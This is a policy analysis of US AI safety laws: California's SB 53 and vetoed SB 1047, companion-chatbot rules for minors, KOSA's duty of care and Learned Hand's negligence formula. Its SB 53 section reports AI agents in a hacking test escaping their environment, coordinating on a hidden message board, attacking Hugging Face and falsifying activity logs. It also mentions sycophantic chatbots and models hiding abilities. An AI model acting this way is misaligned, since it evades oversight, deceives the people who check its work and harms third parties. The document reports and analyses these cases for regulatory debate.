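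The best argument for SB 53's design is that legislators did not know enough in 2025 to write the safety plans themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench bad policies and waiting can leave people exposed. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their precautions, and the evidence they disclose can inform stricter rules later. This is a reasonable way to learn about risk, but how much it reduces risk depends on the precautions each company chooses.

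### The first alleged violation

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had published voluntary safety frameworks before the law existed, which gave them a starting point. Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 in December 2025.

The first public accusation came within six weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework in releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The framework required special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had treated the model as high risk, but the Midas Project said the company did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

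OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for models that combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and said this model lacked that ability.

OpenAI may have been right about what it had meant. But a company that writes an unclear rule can choose the reading that suits it, and the attorney general has to prove that another reading is correct before a court can impose a penalty. SB 1047 would have made it harder for companies to do this, because it required protocols to state their requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" compliance. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement, and adding one would be an easy improvement.

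In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Office of Emergency Services will not publish its first annual summary of incident reports until 2027, so outsiders have had little way to check compliance.

### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

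The same August 10 hearing was about an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters off, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The agents found a way out and went looking for the answers to the test. Mission Local, drawing on an investigation by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found a secret message board set up by other agents, and around 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

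Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the damage was far below the $1 billion in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The only remaining ground for a report was deception, but according to KQED, the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

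The state's reading is open to question. The exclusion covers deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it was also testing whether agents would falsify their logs to fool its staff. If "this behavior" means the deception, the exclusion does not obviously apply. The state would still have to find that the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but hundreds of agents escaping a test and attacking another company could plausibly meet that standard.

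Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. That definition fits this case better than anything in SB 53. But a faster reporting deadline would not have stopped the attack, because OpenAI says it learned days later, from Hugging Face, that it had lost control.

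The yearly audit required by SB 1047 might have done more. OpenAI chose to let METR and Redwood investigate, and it set the terms. The investigators could study only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated or fixed the problem. SB 1047 would have given an auditor the right to see unredacted material and required it to assess the company's internal controls. It is unclear whether a yearly audit would have caught a flaw in one test environment.

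In late August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### The attorney general turns to older laws

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

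OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, which the state had passed the year before to regulate this kind of company. A public nuisance is conduct that interferes with the public's safety or comfort. California has used public nuisance law against makers of lead paint, but it is an odd law to use against a company whose software escaped from a test.

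The remedies probably explain much of the choice. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. SB 53's penalty section provides for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask for a court order directly.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and of making misleading statements about safety. The first could have violated SB 53 if the policies were in OpenAI's published framework, and the second if the statements concerned catastrophic risk. No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, so the law's central mechanism remains untested.

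### California goes back to what it vetoed

Without waiting for the lawsuit, Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. These laws address one weakness of the White House accord, under which nobody decides who is fit to be an auditor.

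On November 18, Newsom's administration published recommendations that go well beyond both of Wiener's bills. Under the recommendations listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, not the companies, would set baseline standards. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, whereas SB 1047 only required developers to be able to carry one out. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

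In the announcement, Newsom accused President Trump of leaving regulation to the companies and "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". SB 53 fines companies for breaking their safety rules, but it too lets them write those rules. The recommendations would fix that, though they have no legal force until legislators enact them.

### New York and Colorado

New York moved from an approach like SB 1047's to one like SB 53's faster than California did. In June 2025, its legislature passed Assemblymember Alex Bores's RAISE Act, which then resembled SB 1047. It barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it, and the 2026 amendments replaced most of it with duties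 modeled on SB 53. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless Congress overrides it first.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a framework and comply with it | Publish a framework and comply with it |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required | Not required |
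| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

New York kept a few differences from California. Its deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's usual one, its penalties are higher for repeat offenders, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will oversee developers. But the shorter deadline helps only when an event meets the law's definition of an incident, and New York borrowed heavily from California's definitions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a law built on transparency, safety frameworks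 and incident reporting.

Colorado did enact a duty of reasonable care, but against a different harm. Its 2024 AI Act required developers, and the businesses that use their systems, to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. The Act was due to start on February 1, 2026, but the legislature postponed it to June 30, 2026 in a special session in August 2025. Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI sued on April 9, 2026 to block the Act on constitutional grounds. Legislators repealed the Act in May 2026, before its duty of care came into force, and replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which starts on January 1, 2027. The new law drops that duty and instead requires businesses to tell people when they use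 automated technology in such decisions, explain unfavorable results and offer a human review.

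## Companion chatbot laws: required features for products used by minors

California's SB 243, by State Senator Steve Padilla, has required companion chatbots to have particular safety features since January 1, 2026, instead of leaving all the safety rules to companies. Several other states have borrowed from the law.

### What SB 243 requires

The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) gives operators some duties toward everyone and others only toward users they know are minors. For every user, an operator must:

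- disclose that the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human
- maintain its protocol on suicide and self-harm, including crisis referrals, and publish the details
- warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors

For a user it knows is a minor, the operator must also:

- disclose that the chatbot is AI, whether or not anyone would be misled
- remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
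- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct

The last duty covers only pictures and direct encouragement, so a chatbot could carry on a written sexual role-play with a 13-year-old without clearly breaching it. Written conversations are a large part of the problem. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in Colorado whose chatbots continued sexual conversations after she asked them to stop.

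The yearly report due from July 2027 will also be hard to interpret, because it contains only the operator's referral count and a description of its protocols. If one company reports 40,000 referrals and another reports 2,000, the first might have more distressed users, a better detector, or 20 times as many customers. The number of users would help distinguish these explanations, but the law does not let operators include it.

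SB 243 lets injured users sue but does not designate a public enforcer. It also preserves their rights under other laws, so a family can add a negligence claim to the same suit.

### A conversation with a 15-year-old

Suppose that a 15-year-old girl in California signs up for a companion app one afternoon in December 2026.

The operator must warn a teenage user that the product may not suit some minors, but it does not have to ask her age. If she enters her real birth date, the operator knows she is a minor and owes her the three extra duties. If she claims to be 19, the operator probably does not owe her those duties, even if she later mentions her tenth-grade homework, because it can argue that it did not know she was a minor. Advocates raised this problem as soon as the law passed, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

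Assume that she tells the truth. At 4:00 the app discloses that she is talking to AI, and they start chatting about school.

At 4:40 she writes that everyone would be better off without her. This probably expresses suicidal thoughts, but a detector that looks for the word "suicide" would miss it. SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, though the Daily Journal points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

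At 4:50 she writes that she has been cutting herself. This leaves little doubt, and under its protocol the operator must refer her to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator does not have to tell her parents, bring in a human employee, end the conversation, or find out whether she contacted anyone.

A girl might ask a companion chatbot to keep a conversation between them, and the chatbot might agree that her mother wouldn't understand. California's SB 243 has no rule against a chatbot discouraging a child from talking to an adult.

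At 5:30 the chatbot sends a message that encourages her to hurt herself again. This is not necessarily a violation, because the law requires the operator to maintain a protocol *for preventing* such content, not to ensure that it never appears. The operator would argue that it had a serious protocol that failed once. Her family would reply that a protocol that lets this through does not meet the requirement. Because the law's most important duty works more like a standard than a rule, a court would have to judge how good the protocol was, and the transcript alone might not settle the case.

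A minor who has a long conversation with a companion chatbot gets a reminder to take a break. If the chatbot refers the minor to a crisis service, the operator adds the referral to its yearly count but has no duty to check on the minor afterward.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

On October 13, 2025, the day he signed SB 243, Governor Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. That bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviors, including encouraging self-harm or violence and engaging in sexually explicit interactions.

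AB 1064 would have required the operator of the app in the example to block the girl from using it until the operator could rule out the 5:30 message. Her family would have needed to show only that the chatbot's failure was foreseeable when the company offered it to her, not that the protocol was inadequate.

Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether. The objection has merit, because a language model can produce an enormous range of text and testers regularly find ways around its safeguards, so a careful lawyer could rarely call a harmful answer unforeseeable. Supporters could accept that consequence and argue that if a company cannot stop its product from encouraging a child to self-harm, it should not offer that product to children.

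Lima-Strong (2025) concluded in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that the governor had largely sided with the technology groups. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, blamed the bill's defeat on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Its chief executive, James Steyer, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger" (Newsday). OpenAI praised Newsom for signing it.

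A few months later, the two organizations were working together on a California ballot measure to regulate chatbots. They dropped it after child safety and civil society groups objected to its content and to the decision to bypass the legislature, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Legislators built on the measure in two parallel bills, SB 1119 in the Senate and AB 2023 in the Assembly.

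### Adam's Law

Only SB 1119 became law. AB 2023 passed the Assembly in May, but the Senate moved it to the inactive file on August 30 at Padilla's request (CalMatters, *AB 2023*, 2026). SB 1119 cleared the legislature the next day, 39–0 in the Senate and 64–4 in the Assembly, and Newsom signed it on September 10. The law is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT.

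The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but changes almost all of an operator's duties to children. Most of the changes take effect on July 1, 2027.

The operator can no longer rely on not knowing a user's age. It must use the age bracket that a phone's operating system or app store sends under another California law, or give every user the protections meant for children. Using the age bracket is less intrusive than checking identity documents, but the operator may mistake a child for an adult if a parent hands down a phone with an adult's account still on it.

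Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess its risks to children and take steps that "reasonably mitigate" the ones it identifies. This is close to a duty of care, but the operator has to mitigate only the risks in its assessment, so a less thorough assessment can leave it with less to fix. The law requires the assessment to be comprehensive, however, and a prosecutor could argue that it was not.

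The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from engaging in 14 behaviors with a child. Some are those in AB 1064, such as encouraging self-harm. Others concern the chatbot's relationship with the child, including simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, and encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

If the 15-year-old had the same conversation in July 2027, the chatbot's remark about her mother would be one of the things the operator must try to prevent. By default, a child gets one hour per session and two hours a day, so she would reach a time limit at 5:00, ten minutes after she mentioned cutting herself. The text makes no exception for a child in crisis, so a sensible operator would make sure the last thing on the screen was a crisis line.

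When a chatbot operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, California's law requires it either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher reported for CalMatters, in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026), that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat, but the law lets them choose either response. An operator must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

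That choice is one of several concessions. The version that the Assembly committee analyzed in July would have required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm. It also included yearly audits, punitive damages, and access to audit data for researchers. The final law drops the punitive damages and researcher access. It requires the first audits by January 1, 2029, and then every two years, but exempts companies with revenue below $500 million until 2032.

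Families also have a narrower right to sue than under SB 243. They can recover actual damages but are not guaranteed $1,000 per violation, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. They cannot sue over a poor risk assessment. Public prosecutors, however, can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could therefore bring penalties of up to $50 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

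SB 1119 leaves a six-month gap in California's protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's three extra duties toward known minors, and because the deletion has no delayed start, it should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for California bills signed in 2026. The replacement duties begin six months later. From January through June, neither law will require an operator to take measures against sexually explicit images in a child's chat or to remind the child to take a break, though laws on child sexual abuse material will still apply. Legislators may have deleted the duties because the industry group TechNet had complained that the two laws overlapped. They probably did not intend the gap, and a short bill could close it.

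### Three states, three definitions

New York's companion chatbot law took effect in November 2025, before California's. Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington enacted their own in 2026, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). These laws require fairly similar features but differ more in their definitions and in who enforces them.

| | California, SB 243 | New York | Nebraska, LB 1185 |
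|---|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots | Those able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Those that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about feelings, and sustain a personal dialogue | Conversational chatbots, except those housed within another service |
| Main duties | AI disclosure and crisis protocol for all; reminders and sexual content limits for known minors | AI disclosure, repeated every three hours, and crisis protocol, for users of any age | AI disclosure and crisis protocol, with extra limits for minors |
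| Who enforces | Injured users | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Attorney general |

California's SB 243 covers chatbots that are capable of meeting social needs, whatever the company built them for. It therefore applies to a chatbot in a social network's messaging feature that teenagers talk to about their problems. It probably also covers general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, since it exempts only bots used solely for purposes like customer service or productivity.

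New York's law probably applies to a chatbot that asks, without prompting, "Are you still sad about Friday?" If the chatbot discusses sadness only when the user raises it, the company can argue that its product falls outside the law's definition. But the law avoids the problem of what an operator knows about a user's age, since it protects users of all ages equally.

Nebraska's bill would not cover this chatbot, because it is part of a larger service, but it would cover a stand-alone app that ran on the same model and gave the same answers.

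Most of the proposals in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) rely on attorneys general for enforcement, while a significant minority would also let individuals sue. A cofounder of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, warned in Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* that an attorney general may lack the staff to enforce these laws. Companies argue that private suits encourage frivolous litigation.

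### Google and the exemptions

Bills in other states had exemptions like Nebraska's. Transformer compared six bills from early 2026, in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska, that closely resembled a new Oregon law. Five exempted chatbots built into another service, an exemption that Transformer noted could cover companies like Google and Meta. Google supported the Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska bills, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing.

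An NPR investigation in September 2026 found that technology companies had contributed heavily to drafting many state bills. Some of these bills had already become law, with wording that NPR said would exempt most of the most popular chatbots.

Legislators often copy each other, so similar text in six states does not prove that one company wrote it. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Whoever wrote it, the exemption is much more useful to a company that builds its chatbot into search, email or a phone than to one that sells a stand-alone app.

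Some exemption is reasonable, because a bank's help window or a search engine's summary box doesn't need break reminders. But the exemption should depend on what the chatbot can talk about, and SB 243 has a good example. It exempts a video game character only if the character is limited to replies about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a dialogue on unrelated topics. A similar test would exempt a bank's help window but not a full chatbot inside a social network.

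The bills also differed on when protections for children applied. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and Arizona's covered only minors who held an account. A minor who used a chatbot without signing in would get none of Arizona's extra protections, however obvious their age. The Chamber of Progress worried that Hawaii's wording would push companies to verify ages or collect too much data about their users.

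The Trump administration has sent states mixed signals. MultiState reports that the administration asked Congress not to preempt state laws protecting children from harmful chatbots. But White House officials pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to change their AI bills, and some sources described this as pressure to weaken or abandon the bills (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

### Three bills in Congress

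A federal law could end the variation, but the three main proposals disagree about whether children should use these products at all.

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. A ban depends on a reliable age check, so the bill as introduced would require chatbot companies to verify the age of every user, including adults. A typed birth date would not be enough.

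The CHATBOT Act relies mainly on parental controls instead of a ban, so parents could decide how their children use chatbots. This approach works best for children whose parents have the time and interest to use the controls.

The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, is closer to Adam's Law. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the act as a framework for child safety, privacy and parental empowerment that responds to children's growing reliance on chatbots for emotional support.

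None of the three had become law by early December 2026. In August a Senate committee advanced four child safety proposals, some dealing with chatbots, but the House had already passed a package that several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Senators then looked to the annual defense policy bill, which Congress almost always passes, to get online safety legislation through before the session ended. In mid-November, Mollenkamp (2026) reported that they still saw a chance, in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*.

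### Age checks, patchworks and lost tools

Some groups that criticize these laws accept the need to protect children. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), published by the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, favors transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. It criticizes lawmakers for copying age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media bills. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, warns that some proposals are likely to create new problems.

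The privacy objection to age verification is strongest against the GUARD Act. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and debts, and a company that also holds a copy of their driver's license has a dangerous collection of data. The objection is weaker against Adam's Law, which uses an age signal meant to protect privacy. An operator learns only the user's age bracket, and can skip the check entirely by treating everyone as a child.

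The second option would give adults the children's version, so few companies are likely to choose it for a popular product. A company could also bar minors, which would free it from most of Adam's Law, but it would still have to check ages and explain publicly how it does so. If many companies bar minors, California will move closer to the outcome Newsom cited as his reason for vetoing AB 1064.

Ambrose also warns of a patchwork of state laws, with nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced. Supporters answer that Congress has left them no choice. Padilla said that California was "filling the regulatory void" and that Adam's Law could become a national blueprint (California Senate's *A Victory for Children*). A company can easily handle different reminder intervals by using the shortest one everywhere. Different definitions are more expensive because the company has to work out state by state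 whether its product is covered. But some of that variation comes from exemptions that favor the industry.

The objection that children will lose useful tools is the hardest to dismiss. Adam's Law limits a child to two hours a day across an operator's companion chatbots, and time spent on algebra counts the same as time spent on role-play. OpenAI, which supported the law, said it preserved "continued access to useful AI tools", and a parent can raise the limit. But nobody can change the default settings unless a parent's account is linked to the child's, so a 17-year-old whose parents won't set up an account can't get more than two hours a day, even to study for an exam.

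The same teenager may also have good reasons to avoid a linked account. Under Adam's Law, an operator should not alert a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child, which would protect some children in abusive homes if the operator knew about the abuse. The operator must also tell children with linked accounts that it may alert a parent to signs of danger. This warning is fair to children, but some will tell the chatbot less because of it.

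### Do the features work?

There is little evidence on whether the required features work. The most relevant test is Common Sense Media's October 2026 review of ChatGPT for Teens, which found the product's crisis referrals unreliable. Nearly all these laws require such referrals, and California had required them for nine months by the time of the review.

Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter laws, so it has an interest in finding failures. But it had also worked with OpenAI on the ballot measure earlier that year, so it is hard to dismiss as an opponent of the company. The rating suggests that requiring a protocol is not enough to make referrals dependable. It doesn't establish that OpenAI broke SB 243, because the company may maintain a protocol and still make unreliable referrals.

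Testing whether a chatbot gives a referral also doesn't measure whether the referral helps. NPR reports that Google, responding to a lawsuit over a Florida man's suicide, said its Gemini chatbot had referred him to a crisis hotline. The case shows that a chatbot can comply with this part of the law and the user can still die by suicide. One death doesn't show that referrals are useless, since people who call a hotline and recover rarely make the news.

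There is better evidence for the harm that the newer rules on flattery are meant to prevent. The Assembly committee cites a study by Stanford computer scientists in which AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people did. After a single conversation with a flattering model, participants were less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, and more convinced that they were right. They also trusted such models more and wanted to keep using them, which gives companies a reason to keep the flattery. The study supports regulating flattery, but it did not test whether a rule against "excessive praise" would reduce it, and "excessive" will be hard to define.

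Break reminders may change nothing if they only repeat that the user is talking to a chatbot, because a lonely teenager who has been talking to one for three hours almost certainly knows that already. The one-hour daily limit in Adam's Law at least ends the session, but it applies to each operator separately, so a teenager could move to another company's product.

Better evidence should become available slowly, with the first referral counts due after July 2027 and the first audits of large operators due by January 2029. Each audit report must document how the operator tested whether its safeguards work, which a parent choosing a chatbot would want to know. But the copy sent to the attorney general is confidential, and the operator only has to publish a "high-level summary".

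## The Kids Online Safety Act: a general duty of care and the dispute over it

Adam's Law lists 14 behaviors that an operator must try to prevent when its chatbot talks to a child, but no legislature can list every way a product might harm children. The central clause of the Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA, would instead require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from certain harms and let the platforms choose the precautions. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the bill in 2022 with social media in mind. Congress has never enacted it, but several newer proposals would put a similar duty on chatbot companies.

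### The clause, phrase by phrase

The Senate Commerce Committee advanced the current version of the bill on August 5, 2026. The bill's central requirement is that a covered platform "exercise reasonable care in the creation and implementation of any design feature" to protect minors from a list of harms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026).

"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, so a platform could comply even if some minors still came to harm.

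The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), as Blackburn introduced it, defines "design feature" more narrowly than the term suggests, as any part of a platform that will "encourage or increase the frequency, time spent, or activity of minors". Its examples include infinite scrolling, notifications, badges and appearance-altering filters. The duty therefore applies to features that increase minors' use of the platform. The definition less clearly covers a safety feature that the company never built.

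The August version lists these harms:

- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behavior
- depression and anxiety, if the symptoms are objectively verifiable and clinically diagnosable and the disorder is related to compulsive usage
- patterns of use that indicate compulsive usage
- threats of violence so severe, pervasive or offensive that they affect a major life activity
- sexual exploitation and abuse
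- the distribution, sale or use of drugs, tobacco, alcohol or gambling
- financial harm from deceptive practices

The 2025 text defines compulsive usage as persistent, repetitive use that significantly affects activities such as sleeping, learning or socializing. It defines a minor as anyone under 17.

That text also limited the duty to harms that a "reasonable and prudent person" would agree the platform could have foreseen and that the design feature contributed to. The Congressional Research Service does not mention this limit in its summary of the August version. A court would probably require foreseeability anyway, since negligence law ordinarily does.

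### How the duty narrowed

In 2022 the senators wanted platforms to act in a minor's best interests. An early draft required them to prevent "physical, mental, financial, developmental, or other material harms" and listed examples. Amendments Blumenthal proposed that year, published by the U.S. Senate, struck that phrase and left only the listed harms.

In February 2024 the bill's sponsors tied the duty to design features and let only the Federal Trade Commission enforce it. Earlier versions would have let state attorneys general enforce the duty, and LGBTQ groups feared that some attorneys general would use it against material about gay and transgender people.

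On July 30, 2024, the Senate voted 91–3 to pass KOSA as part of a larger package, which the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024) describes. A House committee approved its own version that September, but the full House never voted on it.

Blackburn and Blumenthal added two limits to the duty when they reintroduced the bill in May 2025, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*. The government could not enforce the duty on the basis of users' protected speech, and the duty would cover depression and anxiety only if they had diagnosable symptoms and were linked to compulsive usage.

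Most of these changes answered objections about free speech, but they also gave platforms new defenses. A company facing a claim over a 14-year-old's depression could now argue that it came from what she read rather than how long she scrolled.

### Whether it covers chatbots

KOSA almost certainly does not cover a stand-alone chatbot such as ChatGPT. It covers online platforms, video games, messaging applications and video streaming services that minors use or are likely to use. The 2025 text defines an online platform as one that "predominantly provides a community forum for user-generated content", and a conversation with a model is not a community forum. A regulator could argue that a companion app is a messaging application, because the bill does not define that term, but most readers would take it to mean an app for messaging other people.

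The committee evidently agreed. In remarks reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, Chairman Ted Cruz described KOSA as covering social media, games, messaging and video. He then turned to separate bills on AI, including his own CHATBOT Act.

The duty of care could still apply to a chatbot inside a covered platform. If Instagram offers teenagers an AI character that remembers them and sends messages to bring them back, the character is a component of the platform that increases their activity, so Meta would owe reasonable care in designing it. The text of the CHATBOT Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, covers a service that provides an AI chatbot "as its primary function", which would include ChatGPT but not Instagram's character.

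If both bills passed in those forms, the same model could be subject to different rules depending on where a teenager used it. On Instagram, KOSA's duty about engagement features would apply. In a stand-alone app, the company would need parental consent and the most protective settings for teenagers. Cruz said the company would also have to make reasonable efforts to stop the chatbot from facilitating suicidal thoughts.

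The case for extending KOSA's duty to all chatbots is fairly strong, but copying its text would create a problem. The 2025 version does not require platforms to stop a minor from deliberately searching for or specifically requesting content. That exception makes sense for a social network, where the concern is what an algorithm shows people who didn't ask for it. But nearly everything a chatbot writes is a response to a request, so the same exception could excuse a chatbot that gave a starvation diet to a 14-year-old who asked for one.

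### Learned Hand's formula

A well-known judicial explanation of what reasonable care requires comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for leaving it unattended.

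Hand used three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P), and the size of the harm (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, given how busy the wartime harbor was.

Few precautions eliminate a risk, so economists usually compare the burden with the *reduction* in expected harm. Suppose a chatbot company is considering a safeguard that detects conversations with teenagers in crisis and passes them to trained staff. The numbers below are invented.

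The company has 2 million teenage users. Without the safeguard, its chatbot contributes to 10 serious injuries a year, or one for every 200,000 of those users. The safeguard would prevent four of these injuries. If each injury causes a loss of $5 million, the safeguard would prevent $20 million of harm a year.

Staff and software cost $6 million. The detector also interrupts 300,000 harmless conversations, for example, when a teenager is writing a sad short story. If each interruption costs a user $10 in lost time and annoyance, that adds $3 million, for a total burden of $9 million. Because this is less than $20 million, reasonable care requires the safeguard.

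The answer changes easily:

| What changes | Injuries prevented | Harm avoided | Burden | Does reasonable care require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | $20 million | $9 million | Yes |
| Injuries are one-fifth as common | 0.8 | $4 million | $9 million | No |
| The safeguard prevents 10% of injuries, not 40% | 1 | $5 million | $9 million | No |
| There are ten times as many false alarms | 4 | $20 million | $36 million | No |

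### What a court could not know

A court would have trouble with almost every number in that table. The company can count conversations about suicide, and OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But the company rarely learns what happens after someone closes the app. Even when it does, a high injury rate among its users would not show that the chatbot caused the injuries, because unhappy teenagers are more likely to confide in a chatbot.

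The safeguard's effect is even harder to measure. A company could give the safeguard to half its users and compare the groups, but with one injury per 200,000 users, the difference might be too small to distinguish from chance. Few ethics boards would approve withholding a crisis safeguard for such a test.

The cost of staff and software is much easier to establish, although the company has a reason to exaggerate it. Putting a value on a death or injury is uncomfortable, but juries do it in injury cases, and the US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million when it assesses safety measures.

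In practice, courts seldom do this arithmetic. They look at what the company knew, what alternatives it had, and what its competitors did. Competitors' behavior is useful evidence but does not settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another maritime case, two tugs had lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they lacked working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry could lag behind in adopting an available precaution.

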